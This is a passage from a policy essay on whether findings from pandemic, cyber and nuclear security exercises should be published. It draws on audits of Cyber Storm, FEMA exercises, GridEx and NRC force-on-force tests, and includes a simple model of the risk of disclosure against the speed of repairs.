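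Within months, American hospitals were short of masks and states were bidding against each other for them. *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded* (2020), a New York Times story republished by Pulse Uganda, says that the planning happened "many layers down in the bureaucracy" and apparently never got enough attention from the White House or Congress. The exercise did help some participants. Dozens of officials from Connecticut's health department had taken part, and many of them were leading the state's response by the following spring, according to a Hartford Courant story carried by Government Technology.

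The usual argument for secrecy is weaker for a pandemic exercise than for a cyber exercise, because a virus can't exploit what a report reveals. Still, the confusion might have encouraged somebody planning a biological attack, and foreign suppliers might have raised their prices if they had known how badly Washington would need masks. The department seems not to have worried much about these risks. The final report told recipients to keep it in a locked container and share it only with people who needed to know. Yet when somebody requested it on 4 May 2020, officials reviewed all 73 pages and released them on 16 September without redactions. By then the pandemic was under way and masks were scarce, so any harm from disclosure should have been near its greatest. Officials had found nothing in the report that the law allowed them to withhold, or at least nothing they chose to withhold.

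The effect of earlier publication is harder to judge. If the department had published the draft in October 2019, Congress would have had about three months before the first American cases. That was too little time to build mask factories, but Congress could have settled who was in charge, prepared emergency funding and ordered some supplies before the rest of the world did. However, it might well have ignored a report about a simulated bird flu outbreak.

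### Exercise Cygnus and the UK's publication deadline

Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, simulated a severe influenza pandemic over three days with more than 950 people from central government, the National Health Service, local emergency services and prisons. Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, told a conference that December that the country could not have coped with the number of bodies. Officials completed the report in 2017 but did not publish it. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government released the report that October, after Moosa Qureshi, a hospital doctor, pursued it under freedom of information law.

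The report concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One of its more detailed warnings concerned social care. Hospitals planned to free beds by discharging patients, but local planners doubted that care homes and home carers could look after them. In the spring of 2020 hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, according to the National Audit Office, and many had not been tested for the virus. The number of deaths this caused is disputed. Publishing the warning in 2017 would clearly have been useful to care home operators, and it seems unlikely to have helped an adversary.

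Officials acted on part of the report. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017 and drafted emergency legislation, which ministers later used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Much of the board's other work stopped when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Because the findings were unpublished, few people outside government could have asked about the unfinished work.

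In July 2024, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel evidence, recommended that the UK's four governments publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months of its end, with findings, lessons and recommendations. It said they should publish an action plan within six months, stating who will do what, and keep the reports and plans in a single online archive for people who work on emergencies. The inquiry allowed an exception for national security.

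This asks for more than the American practice described in earlier sections. The action plan resembles the improvement plan required by HSEEP, the American exercise standard, but it would be public. Organisers would also have to meet a deadline instead of choosing when to publish. CISA's last three Cyber Storm reports each took about five months, and the first Cyber Storm report and FEMA's 2022 summary took about seven, so all of them would have been late. The GridEx VIII report would have been a couple of weeks late. The weak point is the national security exception, because a ministry could invoke it for almost any cyber exercise, and for many parts of a pandemic exercise that involve the armed forces or vulnerable supply lines.

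The UK government replied to the inquiry in January 2025 and announced a national pandemic exercise for that year. Exercise Pegasus followed in stages from September to November. Counted from the November stage, the inquiry's timetable called for a report by February 2026 and an action plan by May. Governments that run an exercise in stages can argue about when it ended, and each stage they add postpones both dates. A firmer rule would set separate deadlines for each stage, so that later stages could not delay the findings from September.

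## Are weaknesses fixed when the public cannot see them?

Auditors have checked the follow-up to several American exercises and found mixed results. The Department of Homeland Security took four and a half years to carry out everything it had planned after the first Cyber Storm. FEMA had completed fewer than 40 percent of its fixes from two national exercises when the department's inspector general checked. Five departments then reported closing nearly all their items from the next two exercises, but some were closed without being fixed.

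No study seems to have compared follow-up on published findings with follow-up on restricted ones, so nobody can say with confidence that secrecy makes weaknesses last longer.

### The 66 activities after Cyber Storm I

The best-documented case is the first Cyber Storm. Two House committee leaders asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) what the department had done about the exercise's eight lessons, and GAO published its findings in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). The auditors compared the department's list of planned activities with documents showing that staff had carried them out. They also attended the second Cyber Storm in March 2008 and interviewed participants from federal agencies, industry and the states.

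The department had turned the eight lessons into 66 activities. By June 2008, 28 months after the exercise, it could prove that it had finished 42. It said it had finished one more but had no evidence. Sixteen were under way and seven had not started. The department had set completion dates for the seven but not for the 16, which could therefore have stayed "ongoing" indefinitely. One of the 16 was guidance for industry information-sharing centres on how to talk to the public about cyber security.

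GAO recommended that the department finish the work before the next Cyber Storm. In September 2010, shortly before Cyber Storm III, the department showed that it had completed all 66 activities, and GAO closed the recommendation.

But completing an activity doesn't always solve the problem behind it. Many of the 66 consisted of hosting meetings, refining procedures or buying tools. Participants in Cyber Storm II noticed some progress, and many said the exercise had led them to update their contact lists. But they also reported many of the same difficulties as in 2006, including uncertainty about the role of the police. In the control room with the absent manager, naming two deputies would complete the corrective action, but the utility would need another drill to learn whether approval now takes 15 minutes or 40.

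### FEMA's corrective actions

FEMA's record begins with the Top Officials exercises, or TOPOFF, which rehearsed responses to terrorist attacks between 2000 and 2007 and later became the National Level Exercises. *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned* (2009), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, found that nobody running the exercises had to plan corrective actions until 2007. Agencies made their own plans, but none could direct the others, so problems that several agencies shared went unresolved.

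One such problem was the colour-coded scale that the government used to announce the level of terrorist threat. The after-action report on the 2003 exercise noted that participants were unsure what each level required them to do, and the reports on the 2005 and 2007 exercises described the same confusion. The exercise managers told the inspectors that changing the policy was beyond their authority. The department abolished the scale in 2011. Anyone who watched the news could have seen this weakness, yet it lasted at least eight years, so secrecy can't be the only reason that fixes are slow.

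Secrecy hindered the people who had to make the fixes. FEMA's exercise staff finished the report on the October 2007 exercise in March 2008. It then went through a security review and on to headquarters, but by March 2009 the department had still not approved its release to the agencies that had taken part. The department had lent earlier reports in the series to a limited number of agencies. FEMA held a one-day conference on the lessons, with a 30-minute presentation, but only 26 of the 56 states and territories attended or watched online.

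FEMA had set up a database, the Corrective Action Program System, where agencies were supposed to record their progress on the fixes. In March 2009 it contained no updates.

A year later, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010) examined whether FEMA had used the 2009 exercise to test fixes from the 2007 one. It counted 54 corrective actions, of which FEMA had built ten into the new exercise. FEMA had a sensible reason for including so few. The 2007 scenario involved bombs that scattered radioactive material, while the 2009 scenario was about keeping terrorists out of the country, and changing the threat tests more of the government's plans. But changing the threat also means that most fixes wait years for a second test.

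The wording of those ten actions is also a problem. Three begin with "Consider", including one to consider using web conferences and chat rooms. An agency could complete an action like that by holding a short meeting and deciding to do nothing.

In September 2012 the inspectors reported that FEMA had completed fewer than 40 percent of the corrective actions assigned to it after the 2007 and 2009 exercises and had not checked that they improved performance, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2012). This happened because FEMA had no clear guidance on tracking fixes and had not decided which mattered most, according to the office's one-page summary, *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012). The inspectors made three recommendations, including that the committee responsible for oversight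 meet regularly, and FEMA accepted them all.

### What "closed" means

Two years later the numbers looked much better. For GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2014), auditors asked five departments about their corrective actions from the 2010 and 2011 exercises, which simulated a terrorist nuclear attack and a major earthquake. Together, the departments reported closing 171 of 179 actions, or about 96%.

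This doesn't show that follow-up more than doubled, because the 2012 inspectors examined FEMA's share of the fixes, while GAO relied on answers from five departments without verifying them. Departments also counted an action as closed if it no longer applied or if they had declined to carry it out. GAO tried to separate these from real fixes, but the entries in FEMA's database often lacked the detail needed to do so.

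One of the eight open actions concerned fire departments, which, unlike the police, had no common way to communicate with one another nationwide. More than four years after the 2010 exercise, the Department of Homeland Security was still "reaching out" to state and local officials about it. A count of closed actions gives this problem the same weight as a minor paperwork problem.

The same departments had closed only 63 of their 102 corrective actions from Hurricane Sandy, which struck in October 2012. They had had less time, about two years instead of three or four. A real disaster may also expose harder problems than an exercise does, or people may put more into a list of fixes after a real failure.

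GAO also learned why the central database was so empty. In 2009 it had recommended that FEMA require other agencies to report their progress. FEMA put a tracking requirement into its plan in 2012, but it had no legal power to enforce it. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice preferred their own methods, and FEMA itself had not entered other departments' actions from the 2011 exercise. FEMA officials said the National Security Council was responsible for monitoring fixes across the government. FEMA (2015) acknowledged in May of that year that it still had difficulty assessing corrective actions that affected several agencies.

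### The 2020 audit and the new tracking system

GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) examined how FEMA learned from real disasters. FEMA's policy required an after-action review of every major disaster. By January 2020, it had completed reviews for 29 percent of the disasters since January 2017. Another 43 percent of the reviews were pending or in progress, and FEMA had dropped the remaining 27 percent or did not know their status. Each regional office had one or two staff for this work, and officials told GAO that those staff were often busy responding to the next disaster.

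GAO also found that FEMA had no formal way to track corrective actions that its regions had passed up to headquarters. By then, FEMA had been trying to track lessons for 13 years. Auditors made some version of this criticism in 2009, 2012 and 2014.

FEMA has since issued rules (January 2022) on which reviews to do first, how long they should take, and when to publish the results. In June 2022 it launched the Issue Resolution System, a database for observations from major disasters, which it planned to fill with records going back to 2017. GAO has closed all four of its recommendations, noting that the database should let FEMA track its fixes "if fully utilized".

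The database is FEMA's official record for disasters that the president has declared. GAO does not mention exercises in its account of the database, so it is unclear whether findings from National Level Exercises are entered there. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still warning that the benefits of these exercises could be lost unless someone is accountable for recording and carrying out the results. It suggested that Congress could evaluate the findings of the 2026 exercise, track the corrective actions and set aside money for them. It also noted that the Department of Energy and the Department of Health and Human Services run their own large exercises, whose recommendations may never be combined with FEMA's.

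### Sharing sensitive information, 2006 to 2024

Outsiders can also judge follow-up by checking whether successive public reports repeat the same advice. The clearest example is the complaint about slow sharing of sensitive information, which recurs in both the GridEx and Cyber Storm reports.

| Exercise | What came out of it |
|---|---|
| Cyber Storm I, 2006 | Exchanging classified information was difficult; participants wanted a way to lower its classification |
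| Cyber Storm II, 2008 | Participants wanted better rules on classified material so that they could share key information |
| GridEx IV, 2017 | Too few utility staff held security clearances |
| GridEx VI, 2021 | Faster sharing was again among the recommendations |
| Cyber Storm VIII, 2022 | Government was slow to declassify useful information |
| Cyber Storm IX, 2024 | Some people with clearances still could not get information |

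This is a poor record, because the Department of Homeland Security included the problem in its 2006 lessons and had completed all the activities for those lessons by 2010. But the complaint has changed. In 2017 utilities lacked people with clearances, while in 2024 some people had clearances but found they were not enough. Perhaps the government dealt with one obstacle and participants then ran into the next. The players in 2017 and 2024 also came from different industries, so the shortage of clearances in the electricity industry may be no better than before.

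How much repetition proves depends on how likely the complaint would be if things were improving. Suppose that it would appear in every report if nothing had changed, and in 90% of reports if sharing had become much faster, because players would always like information sooner. Someone who starts out thinking that progress and no progress are equally likely, and then reads the complaint in four independent reports, should put the chance of progress at

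0.9⁴ ÷ (0.9⁴ + 1) ≈ 40%

That is only a little below the 50% they started with. If real progress would have removed the complaint half the time, the same four reports would cut the chance to about 6%. The 90% figure seems more realistic for these exercises, because organisers write scenarios that strain communication, and NERC designs GridEx to overwhelm even well-prepared utilities. The same agencies also often take part, so the reports are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence further.

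The wording of recommendations makes progress harder to see. E-ISAC's report on GridEx VI has seven recommendations from the executive tabletop, and five of them begin with "Continue". This may be accurate, because information sharing and plans for restoring power take decades of work, but it gives readers no endpoint or deadline to check. The report could instead have recommended that, by the next GridEx, E-ISAC should pass an unclassified version of a government warning to its members within 12 hours. Readers could have checked that two years later.

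### Why exercises often fail to change organisations

Disaster researchers had noticed the same pattern by the time of the first Cyber Storm. In *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy examined why emergency services repeat mistakes such as unclear command, failed communications and weak planning in one incident after another. Agencies were fairly good at identifying lessons but much worse at the slow work of changing budgets, training and habits.

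The inspectors' reports on FEMA describe several ways that weaknesses go unfixed. FEMA managers admitted that they emphasized running the exercises over making corrections afterwards. Some agencies never appointed anyone to oversee their fixes, and when an appointed person left, the agency often didn't name a replacement. The 2007 exercise had more than 650 evaluators, but some agencies chose theirs so late that they had only a shortened training session the day before. Evaluators at two sites in Portland said they did not fully understand what they were supposed to evaluate. Evaluators in that position are likely to make vague observations, which are hard to turn into specific fixes.

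The sociologist Lee Clarke offers a less charitable explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999), a study of plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and surviving a nuclear war. The organisations that wrote them had little relevant experience and no good reason to believe the plans would work. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" because their main use was to convince other people that the organisation had the danger under control. In a 2009 article, the political scientist Thomas Birkland applied the idea to lessons-learned reports, arguing that organisations often write them to prove that they have done something.

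Clarke's theory fits some of the material in earlier sections, such as the GridEx objectives that NERC marked "Achieved" because more people had turned up. It fits Cyber Storm less well, because the department did carry out its 66 activities, and CISA has published criticism of itself, which is unlikely to reassure the public. The theory also suggests that publication doesn't always help. A document can reassure the public only if the public reads it, so the temptation to write a fantasy is greatest in the public summary. An agency that has to publish everything might fix more weaknesses, or it might just write more cautiously.

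### Does publishing the findings help?

The audits allow a rough comparison between published and restricted findings, but it is not a fair test.

| Exercises | Findings | Follow-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm I (2006) | Public report | 42 of 66 activities done after 28 months; all 66 after four and a half years | GAO checked documents |
| National exercises of 2007 and 2009 | Full reports not public | Fewer than 40% of FEMA's actions done by 2012 | Inspector general's review |
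| National exercises of 2010 and 2011 | Full reports not public | 171 of 179 actions closed by November 2014 | Departments' own statements |

The rows are hard to compare because the agencies, the kinds of fix and the meaning of "done" all differ. Comparing the first two rows would favor publication, while comparing the first and third would count against it. Two members of Congress had also asked about Cyber Storm while GAO was counting, and their questions may have hurried the department more than its public report did.

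Exercise Cygnus and Crimson Contagion can't settle the question either, since it took a disaster to bring their reports to light.

The closest research comes from health care. A 2003 study by Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared Wisconsin hospitals whose performance scores were made public with hospitals that received their scores privately or not at all. The hospitals with public scores did more to improve, especially in areas where they had scored badly. This is decent evidence that publishing results can motivate an organisation more than giving it the same information privately. Publishing a GridEx report would probably have a smaller effect, because it names no failing utility and most people can't choose who runs their power lines. The hospital scores named each hospital, and patients could go elsewhere.

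A study of exercises would need a record of every finding, whether the organiser published it, and when somebody confirmed the fix. It would also need to account for why organisers withhold some findings, since they may withhold the most dangerous weaknesses and also fix them first. FEMA could collect most of this by adding exercises to its new database, with one extra field for whether each finding was published.

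### What auditors and legislators can do

Auditors can see things that the public cannot, and they can publish some of what they learn. The inspectors in 2009 drew on restricted exercise reports. GAO's staff watched Cyber Storm II in person and asked for proof of each completed activity. GAO's 2014 report lists every corrective action from the 2010 and 2011 exercises that the five departments had not yet closed, with the department responsible and its plans. That list is how the public can know about the fire departments. Publishing it seems to have done no harm, and it told readers more about particular weaknesses than most of the organisers' summaries do.

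Legislators can request an audit and then use the results. Bennie Thompson, a Democrat from Mississippi, requested the 2008 audit as chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee. By 2012 his party was in the minority, and in the committee Democrats' *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012) he responded to the 40 percent figure by saying that exercises have little long-term value "unless revealed problems are fixed". A committee chairman can call hearings, while the senior member of the minority mostly has to rely on publicity and persuasion, so this kind of oversight depends partly on election results.

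Auditing is also slow. The inspectors published their count of FEMA's fixes five years after the earlier of the two exercises. Auditors can only recommend changes, and agencies may formally accept a recommendation but change little, as happened with the 2012 tracking requirement.

Auditors sometimes do poor work. In May 2019 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general's office withdrew 13 of its reports on FEMA's disaster responses, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Watchdog Issues Unusual Retraction of 13 FEMA Reports* (2019). In 2011 the office had begun reviewing every disaster to which it sent a team, instead of only some of them. It aimed to judge whether FEMA's initial response was effective, but never set criteria for deciding. Its staff came to think of the results as "feel good" reports.

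The withdrawn reports dated from 2015 to 2017 and concerned real disasters, so their withdrawal does not affect the reviews of exercises described above. The office began its review after members of a House committee complained in July 2017 of inaccuracies. Because the office had published the reports, people outside it could compare them with what they knew of the disasters. Nobody outside government could check a flattering audit of a secret exercise in this way.

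No comparable public audit of GridEx seems to exist. GAO could examine how FERC supervises NERC, but E-ISAC collects little evidence, which would limit what GAO could learn about any one utility. If the utility with the absent manager never names a deputy, its own staff may be the only people who know.

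## How strong are the reasons for withholding results?

Organisers and participants give four main reasons for keeping exercise findings from the public. Attackers could use the findings, people admit mistakes only in confidence, volunteers would stop coming, and regulators or courts could punish a company for what an exercise exposed. The risk of attack justifies hiding a weakness until somebody has fixed it. The other worries are mostly reasons to leave out names. None of the four justifies omitting from a public report how long a typical utility took to respond.

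### What an attacker could learn

If a public report identified the utility with the absent manager, an attacker would know which company to target and that it might take 40 minutes for anyone to cut off a compromised server. The utility might need months to change its procedures, and nobody can withdraw a report once it is online. The people who lost power in an attack would have had no say in the decision to publish.

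US grid regulators have accepted this argument. They used to publish redacted notices when utilities broke the grid's cyber security standards, and in August 2019 staff of FERC and NERC proposed making violators' names public. In 2020 the same staff recommended ending publication of the notices, because identifying violators could expose vulnerable systems to further attacks, Utility Dive reported.

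Attackers read what defenders publish. In September 2025 CISA described an intrusion at a large, unnamed federal agency. The intruders got in through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps and other geographical data, 11 days after the flaw became public. Thirteen days later they used the same flaw to enter a second server, while the agency was still within the federal deadline for fixing it. CISA wrote up this case because the intruders succeeded, so it can't show how much publicity raises the risk on average. But few organisations finish a list of corrective actions in 11 days, so attackers could exploit a published weakness before it is fixed.

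A software flaw is unusually useful to attackers, though, because it works against every unpatched copy of the program. These intruders found this one on the agency's server with an off-the-shelf scanner. A manager's lack of a deputy only helps attackers who are already inside, by giving them more time.

CISA published findings of this second, organisational kind from the same intrusion. The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help, and staff had not tested the plan for a long time. CISA could not remotely access the agency's log-search tool, and had to wait for a committee's approval to install its own monitoring software. These delays closely resemble the 40 minutes in the control room. CISA published the findings nearly 14 months after the agency noticed the intruders, without naming the agency, and it's hard to see how they would help anyone attack it now.

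### How much extra risk is worth taking?

Publicizing a weakness can lead to an attack, but it can also get the weakness fixed sooner. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these two effects trade off.

Suppose a utility would take 24 months to fix a weakness that outsiders don't know about, and 9 months if the finding were public. Let p be the chance in any month that somebody exploits the weakness while it is secret, m the factor by which publication multiplies that chance, and L the loss from a successful attack. When p is small,

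expected loss if secret ≈ 24 × p × L

expected loss if published ≈ 9 × m × p × L

Both p and L cancel out, so publishing gives the lower expected loss whenever m is less than 24 ÷ 9, or about 2.7. If the monthly chance of attack is 0.5% and an attack would cause a $10 million loss, the expected loss under secrecy is about $1.2 million. With publishing, it is $0.9 million if publishing doubles the chance of attack and $1.8 million if it quadruples it.

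The answer doesn't require estimates of p or L, which are very hard to know, but it assumes that an attack would do the same damage whether or not the report is published. If the report also helped the attacker cause more damage, the limit of 2.7 would apply to the two increases multiplied together.

Few organisers would publish on the day of the exercise, and the effect of a delay depends on when the faster repairs begin.

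If the utility speeds up only when the finding is published, each month of delay is another month at the slow pace. Publishing after d months leaves the weakness open for d months at the ordinary risk and then for 9 months at m times that risk. Publishing is better than secrecy only if m is less than (24 − d) ÷ 9. The limit falls to 2 after a six-month delay and to 1 after 15 months, when publishing no longer saves any time because the utility would have finished by month 24 anyway.

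If the utility instead knows the publication date from the start and hurries to meet it, it finishes the repair in month 9 whatever the date, and the extra risk applies only to the months between publication and repair. The limit becomes (24 − d) ÷ (9 − d), which rises with delay. If publication comes in month 9 or later, there is no limit, because the weakness has already been repaired.

If publicity does not speed up the repair, the weakness stays open for 24 months whether or not the results are published. Any increase in the chance of attack then makes early publication worse than secrecy.

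The table gives the largest increase in the monthly chance of attack at which publishing still does no worse than secrecy.

| Months from exercise to publication | Repair speeds up on publication | Repair speeds up at once, to meet a known date | Publicity doesn't speed up repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | No increase |
| 3 | 2.3 times | 3.5 times | No increase |
| 6 | 2 times | 6 times | No increase |
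| 9 | 1.7 times | No limit | No increase |
| 15 | No increase | No limit | No increase |

Announcing a publication date in advance is therefore more valuable than publishing quickly or keeping the results confidential. Under the three-month deadline that the UK's Covid-19 inquiry proposed, publishing could more than triple the chance of attack and still be worthwhile, if the deadline made utilities start work at once. Delay without an announced date wastes months in which publicity could have helped.

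The 9-month repair time is the weakest number, because the closest evidence that publicity speeds repairs is the study of Wisconsin hospitals. If publicity cut the repair time only from 24 months to 18, the limit for immediate publication would be 1.3. Some weaknesses also take years to fix, however embarrassed the owner is. A utility that finds it has no spare for a large transformer may wait years for a new one, so it has a good case for not revealing which substation is exposed.

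Naming utilities in a report probably increases both their risk of attack and the pressure on them to improve. Suppose a report says that 20 of 370 utilities took more than an hour to isolate a server, but doesn't name them. An attacker who picks a utility at random has about a 5% chance of finding a slow one, so this disclosure barely raises the risk for any of them. But it also puts little pressure on the 20, because their customers and regulators don't know which utilities they are.

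### Nuclear plants publish one kind of exercise and withhold another

American nuclear plants take part in two kinds of exercise, and the authorities treat the results very differently. One rehearses the response to a radiation accident, including how state and county officials would warn and protect people nearby. The other is a mock armed attack on the plant.

The accident exercises take place every two years, and FEMA assesses the state and local response. It presents preliminary findings at a public meeting, as it planned to do on 1 May 2026 for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It sends its evaluation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, within 90 days and makes a final report public after about 120 days, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*. HSToday's *FEMA to Assess Pennsylvania's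 Emergency Response Readiness in Nuclear Exercise* gives the same timetable for the Limerick plant. FEMA removes sensitive material before releasing the final reports, according to NRC's *FEMA After Action Reports and Communication Related to Specific Emergency Exercises*.

Salem News (2026) reported that, after an exercise in June 2026, FEMA announced it had checked 85 capability targets in Ohio and found no issues. This result might mean that Ohio was well prepared, that the targets were easy or that everyone had practised for the day. Readers can at least look up the targets in the final report and judge for themselves.

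The NRC names the plants when it reports on their side of these exercises, as in the NRC's *Millstone Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2026). It also publishes violations. In one letter, the NRC told the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, that it had failed to deal properly with broken loudspeakers in a plant's public address system. The company's name, the defect and its grade (White, the second lowest of four) are all public.

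The mock attacks are far more secret. NRC inspectors study a site's defences, use a mock-up of the plant to talk through possible attacks, and work with US special operations troops to design scenarios aimed at its weak points. Attackers with simulated weapons then try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. Part of the security force fights them while a separate shift keeps guarding the plant.

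The public version of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises that inspectors ran at 18 sites in 2025. The inspectors rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the defenders prevented the worst outcome, but only after the attackers had simulated the loss of some of the equipment. The plants' names and the details are in an enclosure that only officials and Congress may read. The NRC says it withholds them to keep information about vulnerabilities from possible adversaries. Congress requires the NRC to report annually in both classified and unclassified form.

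The public can learn a good deal from three totals. Since 2018, zero to two exercises a year have been ineffective, so plants don't seem to be getting much worse or much better at stopping mock attackers. The totals for other inspections are also useful. Cyber security accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. An attacker might use that figure to choose which field to try, but the NRC evidently thought the risk was small.

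But totals also leave questions that only the secret part could answer. All the ineffective exercises since 2018 led to findings graded Green, meaning very low security significance. An ineffective exercise is one in which the guards did not show that they could carry out the plant's approved defence. An outside assessor can't tell whether each failure was narrow and the plant corrected it within days, or whether the grading is too lenient.

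Publicity has mattered to this programme before. Lyman (2026), a critic and the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts its history in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. By 1998, 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed to stop the attackers, although owners had strengthened their security beforehand. The embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the tests, and it did. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the test team, objected internally without success. Staff who agreed with him then took their concerns to the press, and the NRC brought the tests back. Congress wrote them into law in 2005. Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 percent a year.

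Both sides can cite this case. Bad results made the industry want to stop taking the tests, as defenders of secrecy would predict. But the tests survived because outsiders learned that nearly half the plants had failed, and they didn't need to know details such as which fence the attackers had climbed.

The NRC plans to stop running these exercises after 2028 and instead observe one exercise run by the plant's owner at each inspection, because it wants owners to find their own deficiencies. Lyman objects that owners will be able to make the test easier for themselves. If the public gets only totals, it won't be able to tell whether a rise in effective exercises comes from better guards or easier attacks.

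Attackers can use what after-action reports reveal, so it makes sense to be more open about accidents than about attacks. But a cyber exercise produces both kinds of finding. The route an intruder took to a control server is like the weak point in a plant's defences. The time it took to find someone who could approve an isolation is more like the broken loudspeakers, because it matters in any emergency, including an ordinary equipment failure. Organisers who treat every finding as an attack plan withhold more than the NRC does.

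### Would people still admit mistakes?

Evaluators depend on players being willing to report problems. If players expect their words to appear in a newspaper, they may say that everything went to plan, leaving evaluators with no findings to report, even confidentially. A truthful confidential report is better than a public one that leaves out the problems. Bank supervisors make the same argument. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* warns that publishing the results of routine annual bank examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information.

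The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who report mistakes and still publishes most of what they report. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in accounts of dangerous situations, including their own errors. NASA's analysts may phone the writer with questions. They then remove the names of people and companies, make dates and times less precise where they could identify a flight, and return the part of the form with the writer's name. The rest of the report goes into a database that anyone can search.

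The FAA started the programme in 1975 but handed the reports to NASA because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. E-ISAC has the same problem, because it belongs to the body that enforces the grid's standards. An independent collector might receive more lessons than E-ISAC does.

GridEx could not copy the aviation system exactly, because its participants are easier to identify. American airlines fly thousands of similar flights a day, so a pilot who lined up with the wrong runway at a large airport could be one of many. Only a few companies run a regional grid or a big nuclear fleet. If a public report described a slow response by "a grid operator in the mid-Atlantic states", everyone in the industry would guess PJM. The lettered teams in the 2024 Locked Shields scores had the same problem. Organisers can publish details only when, say, at least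 ten participants fit the description, but they would then reveal little about the largest companies, whose failures matter most.

The need for candour also depends on how the organiser gathers evidence. At the June exercise in Ohio, FEMA had 25 evaluators for 275 participants, or one for every 11, so they could time a phone call themselves instead of relying on the caller's memory. The same ratio for GridEx VII's estimated 15,000 players would have required nearly 1,400 evaluators, which is probably not feasible. E-ISAC therefore depends heavily on candour and has a stronger claim to confidentiality than FEMA. The Locked Shields organisers log their results with software, and CISA could time its own scoring group's meetings in Cyber Storm, so the argument from candour hardly applies to those figures.

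Confidentiality doesn't guarantee frankness either, as the thin response to NERC's promise of anonymity after GridEx III showed.

### The promise to GridEx players

A company that takes part in GridEx is practising in front of its regulator, NERC, which can impose penalties of more than a million dollars a day for a serious violation. Players might discover, for example, that the company's recovery plan is out of date, which breaks a NERC standard. Without some assurance that such discoveries won't be penalised, the company's lawyers would tell it not to take part, or to play so cautiously that it discovers nothing.

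NERC assured participants in advance, in its *GridEx IV Fact Sheet*, that "compliance is not a part of the exercise," and described the event as a learning environment. It also promised not to disclose the scenario's premise or participants' names, although companies could announce their own involvement. It closed the exercise to the media and the public, and asked players to refer questions about the details to its press office. Two years later, it repeated most of these terms in its *GridEx V Frequently Asked Questions*.

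This promise was sensible, but narrower than it may sound. NERC did not promise immunity for violations it later discovered by other means, and it could not make promises on behalf of state regulators or the courts. NERC also allowed the exercise to count in a company's favour, as PJM's slides showed. The fact sheet lists standards that players could practise, including those on reporting incidents and recovering computer systems.

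In exchange, NERC received very little. It asked participants to fill in a survey and said it "encourages them to share" lessons. A company that sent nothing got the same protection as one that described its failures in full. The FAA requires more. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty, but only by sending NASA a report within ten days. NERC could similarly extend its promise only to companies that submit their response times and lessons. Some would probably submit vague reports. Even so, in return for not seeing individual companies' results, the public would get a better picture of the industry than it gets now.

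If a company mainly fears being fined, NERC could promise not to impose penalties and still publish response times. Regulators did the reverse after 2020, when they could still penalise a utility without naming it publicly.

The risk of lawsuits is harder to address, because no organiser can promise that a court will ignore a finding. After a blackout, customers suing the utility could use the finding as evidence that managers knew about the 40 minutes and did nothing. But leaving it out of the public summary gives the company limited protection, because a court can order the company to hand over unpublished internal records unless one of the federal statutes on infrastructure information applies. Fear of liability for a known weakness also gives a company a reason to fix it, but the main danger is that the company may decide not to write the weakness down.

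The NRC's approach to accident exercises reduces that danger. Under its inspection procedure, which the NRC (2026) reissued in July, inspectors watch the exercise and the plant's own critique afterwards, and check how the plant handled weaknesses from earlier drills. A plant that recorded and corrected its mistakes can therefore show inspectors a good record, and inspectors can see when a plant has neglected them.

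### Would volunteers stay away?

GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields all depend on voluntary participants. If results were published, the weakest participants would have the most to lose and might be the first to leave. They would then miss the practice they need, and the results would make the industry look better prepared than it is.

The record of existing exercises only partly supports this worry. CISA names the companies that take part in Cyber Storm. GridEx kept names secret, yet the number of participating organisations fell by more than half between 2019 and 2023, so publicity is unlikely to have caused the drop.

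Being listed as a participant is harmless and may even be good advertising. Nobody seems to have tried publishing named failures from a large voluntary exercise, so there is no evidence on how many participants would leave. The nuclear industry's reaction in 1998 suggests that some would try to. The NRC can grade plants on accident exercises by name because a plant that refuses to take part can lose its licence. An organiser that can't compel attendance would be wise to publish pooled results and a list of participants, and to leave named grades to regulators that can.

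Pooled results could be much more precise without scaring anyone. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that CISA blamed poor coordination between teams, too many separate tools and blind spots in cloud services for weaknesses that its simulated attacks exposed. CISA drew these lessons from only two tests, and described how each organisation had performed without naming it. That is more than NERC has published about any utility in GridEx, even though anonymity should be easier to protect among hundreds of utilities.

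### What happens when regulators publish the grades

Banking provides the clearest example of a regulator publishing named results from a hypothetical disaster. Each year the US Federal Reserve runs a stress test to estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. In the 2013 scenario, unemployment rose to 12 percent and share prices fell by more than half. For each of 18 banks, the Federal Reserve published projected losses by type of loan and four measures of the capital the bank would have left.

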